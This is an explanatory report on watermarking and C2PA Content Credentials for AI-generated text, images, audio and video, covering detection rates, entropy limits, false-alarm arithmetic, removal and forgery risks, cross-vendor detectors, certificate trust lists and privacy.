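OpenAI released figures for textGrain on October 5, 2026. With a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words), Rijo reports. Detection in mathematics was "substantially lower". Editing also reduces detection. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article, that in a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. OpenAI calls text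 watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

Mistral published higher figures on December 2, 2026. Its TextOrca detector found 91–95% of watermarked 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Mistral's threshold was ten times stricter than OpenAI's, which makes its result look even better. If all of OpenAI's 200-token passages had equally strong signals and their scores followed a bell curve, an 80% detection rate at the 1% threshold would drop to about 53% at 0.1%. But the companies also used different models and passage lengths, and perhaps different trade-offs between variety and signal strength. The detector matters too. Mistral reports that TextOrca finds more of the watermarks in TextSeal's output than TextSeal's own detector does.

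In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) at Meta ran a fairer comparison. They tested five schemes on the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answered everyday questions, and adjusted the results so that every scheme kept the same variety between answers. The table gives the share of 200-token answers detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

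| Scheme | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark's copula (mixes keyed numbers with private noise) | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, four of the five schemes perform too similarly to rank, given margins of error of two to four points. textGrain did better here than in OpenAI's test, even though the threshold here was stricter, so the model, questions and settings can affect detection more than the scheme does.

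The results in the speculative decoding column call for more caution. Meta makes TextSeal2, and it had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released the code. When Meta followed OpenAI's recipe for speculative decoding, textGrain's detection rate rose from 67% to 84%, but each round of drafting produced 5% fewer tokens.

### Length and entropy

A short unmarked text can easily look watermarked by chance. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, gives the example of an unmarked passage in which 51 of 91 tokens, or 56%, were on the green list. About one in eight unmarked passages of that length would have a share at least that high. At 1,000 tokens, only about one in 13,000 would.

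Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only if the text also has enough entropy, or freedom in the model's choice of words. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice between "grey" at 60% and "overcast" at 40% has 0.97 bits. If the model is 99% sure of one word and gives the remaining 1% to a single alternative, the choice has only 0.08 bits.

Sander and colleagues proved that an unbiased watermark cannot extract more evidence from a token than the entropy that its key takes over from chance. To catch 80% of marked texts with 1% false positives, a detector needs at least

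0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.01) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.99) ≈ 4.6 bits.

Five choices like the one between "grey" and "overcast" could in theory supply that much, but it would take at least 57 nearly certain choices. Real detectors need far more than this minimum, partly because they lack information on how much freedom the model had at each token.

This is why watermarks are hard to detect in factual and technical texts. Names, dates and formulas often leave only one correct continuation. When Sander and colleagues tested programming problems, the detection rate at 256 tokens ranged from 39% for TextSeal to 59% for AutoMark's copula. In competition mathematics, under speculative decoding, the best scheme was detectable in only 41% of answers at 2,048 tokens. Code is also repetitive. In long reasoning on programming problems, 34% of positions followed a run of three tokens that had already appeared,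 and a careful detector counts a repeated combination only once.

The problem extends beyond these five schemes. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that the methods performed inconsistently across the levels.

Translation and proofreading also reduce entropy. A model translating a person's article has to keep the meaning, so it has less freedom in choosing words than a model writing its own. A model that proofreads has even less, because it mostly copies the author's words. If it changes 20 words in a 500-word essay, those 20 words provide most of the evidence of a watermark. Both tasks can produce text whose watermark is hard to detect, even if nobody edits the text afterwards.

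Changing the text later also weakens the signal, because it replaces the model's tokens with ones unrelated to the key. United Nations University quotes Anthropic's warning that its mark may not survive in text that has been "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing."

The green-list example from the previous section shows how mixing in human writing weakens detection. A marked passage of 200 tokens had 130 green ones, which gave a score of 4.2. If a person wrote half of a passage of that length, it would have about 115 green tokens and a score of only 2.1. About one in 60 unmarked passages would score that high. Getting back to 4.2 would take 800 tokens, half of them marked. Meta's software can also search a document for marked stretches, which helps if the AI-written part is a single block. But each extra stretch it tests is another chance of a false alarm, so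 each one must meet a higher threshold.

Heavy editing makes textGrain's weakness at low entropy worse. The formulas of Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee imply that if only a tenth of a 10,000-token text still carries the watermark, detection requires the model's uncertainty about its top choice to be above roughly 10% for textGrain, compared with 1% for the Gumbel method. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formulas describe very long texts and leave out constant factors.

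### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of watermarks and has a false positive rate of 1%. If 100 of the essays are watermarked, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the 900 others, so about 90% of its alarms are right. If only 10 are watermarked, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the 990 others, so only about 45% of its alarms are right. As with the AI-made videos in the first section, an alarm is less likely to be right when marked items are rarer.

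When marked text is edited, the detector flags less of it, and a larger share of its flags are wrong. At the 17% detection rate OpenAI measured after the heavier synonym test, the detector would flag 17 of the 100 marked essays and still flag 9 unmarked ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

False alarms also add up over time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a student who submits 50 essays without watermarks during a degree would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. The stricter threshold misses more watermarks, but a university that might punish students has good reason to accept that.

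These calculations also assume the detector achieves its target false positive rate. Sander and colleagues found that no formula for this rate was exact in practice, so they set each threshold using 10,000 unmarked answers scored under ten keys. Mistral instead designed TextOrca to overstate the probability of a chance match. A university should ask for test results on unmarked student essays, since model-written answers may use different phrases than students do and repeat them more or less often.

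### What theory allows and rules out

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed that a watermark can be made so that only someone with the key can detect it. As Puccetti explains, "undetectable" means that without the key, no feasible amount of computing can distinguish marked from unmarked output, even for a user who chooses prompts in response to earlier answers.

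This is a stronger guarantee than keeping each word's average frequency unchanged. It covers all the answers a user receives, taken together, so a user could never notice a drop in quality, since that would let them tell marked from unmarked text. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the text having enough entropy. A short or predictable answer has to stay unmarked, because adding a signal would change the model's output in a way users could detect.

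An undetectable watermark can still be fragile. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), asked whether a watermark could be "strong", meaning that nobody could remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that this is impossible under two assumptions, even if the key and the detector are secret:

- Someone can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original prompt.
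- Alterations often preserve quality, and enough of them can lead from one good answer to a wide range of others.

The result follows from the need to avoid false alarms. A prompt such as "write an essay on the causes of the First World War" has very many good answers. A detector with a low false positive rate has to treat almost all of them as unmarked, since people might write them. If it is as easy to move from one good answer to another as the second assumption requires, a watermarked answer can be changed into a good answer that the detector treats as unmarked.

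Both assumptions are plausible for a general essay. They are less plausible for a specialist medical report, where only an expert may notice that a small change has introduced an error, and for a short proof, which may have few correct versions. But a text with few good versions has little entropy, so it would also be hard to watermark. The first assumption is also becoming easier to satisfy as AI models get better at judging text.

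The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that every edit destroys a watermark or that removal is easy. Under its definition, an attack also succeeds if the altered text answers the prompt well, even if the text no longer makes the original argument. A watermark can therefore still be useful against people who don't try to hide their use of AI. Xiang Li, the lead author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark's main practical use at present is against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it.

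Measurements of how well watermarks survive rewording vary widely. In Meta's tests, paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark. Puccetti cites earlier work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which found that paraphrasing was not overly destructive because it often left long enough stretches of text intact. These results don't necessarily conflict. Kirchenbauer's green lists distort the model's probabilities, which can produce a stronger signal than the unbiased schemes Meta tested, and a longer text retains more evidence of the watermark after the same amount of rewording.

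### Forged watermarks

Puccetti, who doesn't sell a watermark, compares five general approaches: watermarks, structural marking, metadata, logs of what a model has written, and after-the-fact detection. The study appears in the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), with one study of audio and another of images and video. All three are meant to inform a code of practice on marking. Puccetti finished the manuscript in January 2026, before OpenAI and Mistral announced their schemes, so it doesn't show which current product is best.

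No approach met all of the study's requirements. Puccetti found that techniques that survive substantial edits are vulnerable to forgery, while those that resist forgery, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Combining watermarks with signed metadata helps, but the study concluded that this doesn't fully fix the weaknesses of either.

Forgery can harm both AI providers and human authors. If someone changes the meaning of a marked text and the watermark survives, a detector may attribute a threat or a libel to a model that never wrote it. Puccetti warns that this could expose the provider to legal consequences. A forged watermark could also discredit a human author, for example by making a journalist's article or a witness's statement look chatbot-written.

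A low false positive rate does not protect against forged watermarks. A rate of 0.1% means that one unmarked text in a thousand will match the key by chance, but a forger produces the match deliberately. A very high score could make a forgery more convincing, because people may mistake the tiny probability of a chance match for the probability that the author is innocent. Anyone accused because of a watermark should therefore be able to answer with other evidence, such as drafts and notes.

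### What each result means

A positive result indicates that a passage probably contains text from a particular company's model. The probability depends on the share of marked texts among those tested, as in the essay example, and on whether anyone had a reason to forge the mark. The result doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote. A student who wrote an essay and asked ChatGPT to polish the sentences could get the same result as one who asked it for the whole essay. Li told 樊 that the method can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the statistical relationship between words and the key. A positive result also doesn't identify the user, establish legal responsibility or show that the content is false. 樊 recommends treating it only as a reason for a person to look further.

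A negative result shows only that the detector did not find that company's watermark, which does not justify certifying that a person wrote the essay. In the example with 100 marked essays, about 2% of the essays that pass the check are marked. At the 17% detection rate, that rises to 8.5%, barely below the 10% among all the essays. An essay that passes may also come from a model with a different watermark or none, including ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not add one by default.

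## How are images, audio and video watermarked, and what do the marks survive?

Images and audio have much more room for a hidden signal than text. In a 200-token passage, a watermark can influence at most 200 choices. A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, and most of them can become slightly lighter or darker without anyone noticing.

In a simple, old-fashioned watermark, software raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by one level out of 255, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, flips the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and averages the results. In a marked picture, this average is about 1. In an unmarked picture with 262,144 pixels and a brightness standard deviation of 50 levels, it is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 50 / √262,144, or about 0.1. The mark therefore stands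 out by about ten standard deviations, even though no single pixel reveals it.

Shifting the picture by one pixel defeats this watermark, because the pattern no longer lines up and the detector's result drops to about 0. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area would still leave enough pixels for a signal of five standard deviations, but the detector could measure it only if it could determine where in the original the remaining piece came from.

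Audio has similar room for a watermark, since a CD-quality recording has 44,100 samples per second. *LambdaMark* (2026) explains that modern audio watermarks often hide their changes at the moments and pitches where a recording is loud, because people rarely hear a faint sound beside a loud one. But attackers can exploit this placement, and a weakness in one scheme often carries over to others.

### Training a watermark

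Most recent watermarks use neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind trains two networks together, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that finds it:

1. The encoder takes a picture and makes faint changes to it. It can also hide a message, called the payload, which is a string of bits that might identify the company or model.
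2. Software alters the marked picture at random, as users and websites might, for example by compressing, cropping, resizing or rotating it. It does the same to unmarked pictures.
3. The decoder tries to tell the marked pictures from the unmarked ones, and to read any payload.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while keeping the encoder's changes too small to see.
5. Once training is over, engineers test the decoder on more unmarked pictures and set a threshold that keeps false alarms at a chosen rate, such as 0.1%.

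For detection alone, the training problem is to choose the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is a picture, τ is a random edit and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below the limit ε.

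The choice of edits matters because a network trained to withstand one may fail on another. Gowal and colleagues found that earlier researchers often overlooked simple changes such as small rotations and flips. They listed 30 edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, and adjusted the strength of each so that the picture remained usable.

### Marks built into generation

SynthID's encoder marks a finished picture, but a developer can instead build the mark into the process that makes the picture. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 image watermarks, describes two ways to mark the output of diffusion models.

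The first approach hides the mark in the random noise that the model starts from. Tree-Ring adds a structured pattern to this noise. Gaussian Shading encodes a message in it without changing its statistics. In the simplest version, a positive number stands for 1 and a negative number for 0. Encrypting the message first makes its bits look random, so the noise looks random too. To find the mark, a detector typically has to run the generation process backwards and estimate the starting noise, which takes a lot of computing.

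The second way is to change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Stable Signature retrains part of the model so that every picture it generates carries the mark. This could suit open-weight models because users have no separate watermarking step to skip, although they could still retrain the model to remove the mark.

Google chose to mark finished pictures mainly for practical reasons. It has many generators and keeps replacing them, and a mark tied to one generator would need its own detector. An encoder that works on any picture avoids this, and the payload can record which model made the picture. Damage is also easier to test for, since people can compare the same picture with and without the mark. However, this method always alters the picture slightly and takes extra time. A mark in the starting noise can leave quality intact, but it may make a generator's pictures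 less varied, and that loss of variety is very hard to test for.

### SynthID at Google and OpenAI

According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, the company had put SynthID marks in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. SynthID marks the frames of a video. Software can add much of an audio or video watermark while the model is still generating the file, but it can watermark a still image only after the image is finished.

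Google DeepMind's developers tested whether the marks were invisible by looking at pairs of pictures and guessing which one was watermarked. They usually aimed for a watermark they could spot only 40–60% of the time, which is close to chance. Outside raters then looked for flaws in single pictures without knowing which were marked. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images were the hardest to mark invisibly, and a provider may do better to leave some of them unmarked.

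OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for images on May 19, 2026, and for supported audio on July 31. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the images also carry C2PA Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata. The watermark serves as a backup if the file loses its metadata. The audio has only the watermark.

Anyone can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's verification tool, which checks images for both signals. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, "detected" means the file contains a particular OpenAI signal. The result may include the model and the time of generation. As with text, "not detected" doesn't rule out AI. For instance, an image may come from an OpenAI model that predates the watermark, and OpenAI warns that some audio clips are too short to check.

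Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026. It accepts images, audio and video, and can highlight the parts of a file that probably contain the watermark. This would help a journalist check whether someone had used AI to change part of a genuine campaign video.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.7% of marked pictures even with each of the 30 edits at its most severe setting. The table compares it with three published watermarks in the same test, including Meta's WAM and Video Seal.

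| Edits at their most severe | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (such as compression) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial (such as cropping and rotation) | 100% | 76% | 52% | 16% |
| Several edits combined | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

These results are impressive, but Google DeepMind chose the edits and had designed SynthID to withstand them. The developers of rival watermarks had designed theirs to withstand different sets of edits. Users may also alter images in ways that Google DeepMind didn't test. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-made image in a photograph of a screen. Such a photograph can add tilt, glare and the screen's own pixel grid, so it is usually a harder test than a screenshot. But OpenAI lists screenshots, too, among the things that can weaken or erase a signal.

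Meta uses its own watermark, and in July 2026 Reuters tested the company's new detector on 40 images from its Muse Image generator. GDN Online reported that the detector verified all the originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

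Some watermarks survive cropping much better than others. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes a test on images cropped to a quarter of their area. The decoders for Video Seal and every version of TrustMark read only about half the payload bits correctly, no better than guessing. PixelSeal's decoder read 83% correctly, and 96% were read correctly with WAM, which looks for the mark at each pixel instead of across the whole frame.

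A result of 83% may be enough to detect a mark but not to read its message. PixelSeal's payload has 256 bits, so about 211 would be correct. Random guessing would get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of 8, so a detector checking for a known payload could identify a match with high confidence. But without the original payload for comparison, a detector can't identify which 45 bits are wrong. Even ordinary JPEG compression left about three wrong bits per picture. Designers can repeat information to let the decoder correct such errors, but that leaves fewer bits for the message.

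### Invisibility, capacity and robustness

A watermark can't maximize faintness, capacity and durability all at once. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each bit of the payload its own block of the picture. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a 64-bit payload leaves 1,024 pixels per bit, while a 1,024-bit payload leaves 64. In the brightness example, signal strength grew with the square root of the number of pixels. By that rule, the signal for each bit of the longer payload is a quarter as strong. To compensate for the weaker signal, the encoder would have to change each pixel four times as much, which people might notice.

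Tests show the same conflict. *MetaSeal* (2025) reports that with HiDDeN, an early learned watermark, recovery fell from 98.7% to about 50% as the message grew from 32 bits to 512. Abud and colleagues found StegaStamp the most robust overall of the watermarks for finished pictures, but Google DeepMind's raters noticed more flaws from it than from any of the watermarks they compared it with.

Better training can ease the conflict, and newer methods such as PixelSeal hold more information with less visible damage than older ones. A company that only needs to show that a picture came from its model can also use a short payload and make it very durable. Tracing a picture to one of a million customers takes at least 20 bits, and more to allow for errors.

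### Deliberate attacks

Determined attackers can remove watermarks from images, audio and video, often with little visible or audible damage. Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, from ordinary compression to deliberate removal, and none survived all of them. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but failed when the picture was at an odd angle. Attacks that substantially reworked the picture damaged the watermarks most, especially those added after generation.

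Gaussian Shading and another method that marks the starting noise withstood this rewriting much better. Abud and colleagues therefore recommend built-in marks wherever developers can use them, which conflicts with Google's choice. Both positions are reasonable, since Google needs one mark for many generators and is mainly concerned with everyday edits, while a developer with a single generator and more determined opponents may prefer a built-in mark. But built-in marks can still be removed, according to *WaveMark* (2026).

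Attackers can also imitate a mark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cites an audit of one family of image watermarks in which a single marked picture could be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark, without access to the model or its secret keys. As with text, a forged mark could discredit genuine material, such as real footage of a politician.

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They report that SynthID withstands some weak attacks, but they give detection rates only for the 30 everyday edits. To resist forgery, SynthID makes each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. A company can also store a compact fingerprint of everything it generates and require a suspicious file to carry the watermark and match a stored fingerprint. This becomes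 more expensive and produces more false matches as the database grows, so the company would have to delete old fingerprints.

### Why detectors don't find every company's marks

A decoder learns to find the marks of the encoder it trained with, so a detector for Meta's watermark can't be expected to find SynthID. Sharing a technology isn't enough to solve this. OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tool finds only OpenAI's marks and Gemini finds only Google's.

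| Public tool | Whose marks it finds |
|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao (a South Korean internet company), with Apple to follow |
| Gemini's built-in check | Google |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI |
| Meta's detector | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |

The difference between Gemini and the SynthID Detector, both from Google, suggests that the limits depend partly on what companies choose to share. NVIDIA offers newsrooms an after-the-fact detector that should work on video from many generators, but the EBU had mixed results with the demo.

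One solution would be for every company to adopt the same watermark. Payloads could distinguish the companies, as they already can for SynthID's customers. But a successful attack on the shared watermark could affect all of them, and if the watermark were SynthID, Google's competitors would depend on Google. Meta instead publishes its own watermarking tools as open-source software.

Another solution is a service that runs every company's detector on each file, but the false alarms would add up. If ten detectors each had an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1% of unmarked files would trigger at least one. A platform that checked a million genuine videos would get about 10,000 false alarms, instead of 1,000 with a single detector. To prevent this, each detector would need a stricter threshold and would miss more marks.

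The service would also have to support old watermarks for years, because a company can update its decoder but can't change the marks in pictures that people have already shared. Decoding speed matters too, because Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check files far more often than companies generate them. They suggest running a fast, less robust decoder first and a slower one when necessary.

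The hardest question is who may use the detectors. Fact-checkers and voters need easy access, but an attacker could learn from a detector's answers, and publishing the decoder would reveal even more. As a compromise, Google and OpenAI run their detectors as online services. OpenAI limits how many files each customer of its developer service can check, and Google requires people to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Gowal and colleagues hope that cryptographic signatures inside watermarks will eventually let anyone check a mark, but the signatures would probably need larger payloads than today's watermarks can carry.

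## How do C2PA Content Credentials record where a file came from?

Content Credentials are signed metadata records that can hold a file's whole history, whereas a watermark usually has room for only a short code. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. The records depend on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures.

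A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A digital signature is a code that someone creates from a piece of data with a private key, a secret number that only they should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that the data has not changed since.

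For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a candidate opening a hospital. An editor uses AI to remove a tree from the background, and a news site publishes the result. If the camera supports Content Credentials, it does the following:

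1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photo, such as the time, the camera model and the fact that a camera created it. One assertion contains a hash of the photo.
2. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one.
3. It signs the claim with its private key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, and embeds the manifest in the file.

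If someone brightens one pixel, the photo's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so checking software reports a change. A forger could replace the stored hash with the new one, but that would alter the assertion, whose hash would then no longer match the one recorded in the claim. Updating the claim to match would break the signature, and the forger can't make a new one without the camera's private key.

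When the editor opens the photo, the editing software checks the camera's manifest and keeps it as an ingredient, which is a record of something used to make the new file. The software then writes its own manifest, with a hash of the edited picture. The news site's software does the same when it shrinks the picture for its web page, so the published file contains three manifests.

| Signed by | What the manifest records | Parent ingredient |
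|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created at 10:02; digital photograph; camera model; perhaps the location | None |
| Editing software | Opened; edited with generative AI at 14:30 | The camera's photo |
| News site's software | Opened; resized; published at 16:00 | The edited picture |

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to label an AI edit. The "edited" action has a source type, and one standard value means that generative AI has corrected or enhanced the file. A different value marks pictures generated entirely by a model. The software can also record the location of the edit. In C2PA's example, it marks a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels where AI removed a tree, so a website could outline that area for readers. In a video, it could mark the seconds in which AI replaced a speaker's face. The manifest can also include the editor's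 prompt as an ingredient.

Finally, a reader uploads the published picture to a free checking tool. The tool recalculates the picture's hash, compares it with the one in the newest manifest, and verifies the signature. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Valid" means that the record and picture are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. The third result is that the tool finds no credentials.

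The tool can't check the older manifests as thoroughly, because the original photo is no longer in the file and the tool can't recalculate its hash. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing software therefore checks the original when opening it and stores the result. The reader can still verify the camera's signature, but has to rely on the editing software for the link between the camera's photo and the edited picture. If the camera's manifest includes a thumbnail, the reader can use it for a rough comparison by eye.

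### Who can sign

A signature proves little by itself, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign with them. C2PA therefore uses certificates, as secure websites do. A certificate is a signed document in which an authority confirms who holds a key. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities whose certificates its checking tools should accept. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, explains that these authorities can issue full signing certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

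The programme began in June 2025 and covers products that sign files, products that check them, and certificate authorities. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. The programme started with two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The certificate records the level, so software that checks a file can distinguish a key held in secure hardware from a less protected one.

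C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal that a product works correctly and securely. But slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a sister project at the Linux Foundation, list "self-assertion" as a feature of the first release, so a pass may have depended partly on what companies reported about their own products.

Before the programme existed, C2PA relied on an interim trust list, which it froze on January 1, 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says that checking tools can still use the old list but should move to the new one. During the changeover, one tool may therefore label an older camera's photo "trusted" while another labels it only "valid".

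If someone steals a private key, the authority can revoke its certificate. Suppose the camera signs the hospital photo on March 1, a thief copies its key on April 1, and the authority revokes the certificate on April 10. The photo should remain valid if it has a trusted time-stamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the manifest existed at a given time. Anything the thief signs after April 10 should fail, but a fake the thief signed on April 5 could still pass.

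C2PA (2025) recommends that signing software also check with the authority whether the certificate is still valid and store the response in the manifest. A camera without an internet connection can't do this or get a time-stamp when it takes the photo, but other software can add both later. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

### A signed statement can be false

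If the hospital photo passes every check, the reader knows which products signed which statements and that the picture hasn't changed since the last signature. The statements could still be wrong. A camera set to the wrong date will sign that date. The candidate may have staged the scene, or the site may have published an old photo as new.

The label for AI use is also only a statement by the creator or publisher. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that tools for viewing Content Credentials read this statement and don't examine the picture for signs of AI.

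The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. A claim separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere. For example, a camera might record the time as a created assertion and a caption typed by the photographer as a gathered one.

Some products try to make their statements about a file's origin harder to fake. Someone could photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, which would give the fake a genuine camera signature. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can check whether the subject was three-dimensional, which would help against a photographed screen but not against a scene staged with actors on a real street.

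Advice conflicts on how to treat a file without credentials. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, warns against automatically trusting such files less, because people may have good reasons to withhold the information. C2PA's explainer gives the same advice, but its deployment guidance advises caution, and IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually be a warning sign. For now, the NSA's position is more sensible, because most genuine pictures have no credentials.

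### Finding a lost record

The hash in the manifest is a hard binding. It ties the record to one exact file, so it can reveal a change to a single pixel. But the hash no longer matches after a social network compresses the picture, and many websites remove the manifest.

A soft binding is a looser link that can survive such changes. It can be an invisible watermark containing an identifier, or a fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the picture's appearance. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays similar when the picture changes slightly. C2PA calls a record with a soft binding a durable Content Credential. It works as follows:

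1. The news site stores a copy of the manifest in an online database and adds a watermark or calculates a fingerprint.
2. A social network compresses the picture and removes the manifest.
3. A reader's checking tool finds the watermark, or calculates the fingerprint again, and sends it to the database.
4. The database returns the stored manifest.

The recovered manifest describes the original file. The hash it contains won't match the compressed copy, so the tool can't prove that compression was the only change. If someone had altered the candidate's face but left the watermark intact, the database would still return the news site's record. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail for comparison, and C2PA advises that a person review any fingerprint match.

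C2PA doesn't run a central database. According to IPTC, checking tools have to query the service for each watermark on C2PA's approved list, although a simple open watermark could point them to the right service.

### Who uses the standard

By July 2026, IPTC could list users at every stage of a file's life.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add credentials to AI-generated content |
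| Cameras | Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony sell models that can sign, though Leica and Nikon use older versions of the standard |
| Phones | Google's Pixel phones support the standard; Samsung's Galaxy S25 marks pictures edited with AI |
| Newsrooms | France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast |
| Platforms | LinkedIn shows a "cr" symbol; TikTok uses credentials to label AI-generated uploads |

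TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on some of the UK government's content.

Adoption of the standard is harder to measure. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, over a hundred times the number of products that had passed the conformance programme by May. Products can use the standard without passing, but the larger figure may mostly reflect membership, since the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, has thousands of members. Readers rarely see the records because most sites don't display them without a browser extension.

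Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA announced in February 2026, extended it to live video and plain text and allowed more detailed edit histories. As of July, IPTC knew of demonstrations but no live streaming service using it. Version 2.4, the current version in July, added an assertion for AI disclosure. The assertion must give the type of model, and it can also name the model and describe how closely a person supervised the work.

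### Identity and privacy

The core standard covers devices, software and edits, but not the identity of the people involved. An optional extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) lets a person or organisation add a signed identity. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* treats this as separate from the product's signature. In the hospital example, the publishing software would sign the manifest, and the newsroom would sign a statement vouching for the picture. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, and estimates that a suitable certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

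A manifest can expose someone even if it doesn't name them. A location and an exact time could help the police identify a person who filmed officers at a protest. The standard therefore allows redaction, in which software later removes a sensitive assertion and records that it did so. The original claim contains only a hash of each assertion, so removing one doesn't change the claim or its signature. Software can also encrypt an assertion so that only people with a key can read it.

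Many tools still handle redaction poorly. IPTC recommends that publishers instead remove every earlier manifest and add a new one containing only what they are willing to confirm. This protects sources but removes the evidence from the camera and the editing software. In the hospital example, readers would learn about the AI edit only if the newsroom declared it again.

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) warns that products could override the standard's privacy protections. C2PA tells companies to let creators opt in to signing, but a camera maker or employer could make it compulsory. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech.

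Checking a file can also reveal something about the person checking it. To find a lost record, some tools extract the watermark on the person's device and send only the identifier to the lookup service, while others upload the whole picture. Someone checking a leaked photo would have good reason to prefer the first kind.

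## Where do Content Credentials fail?

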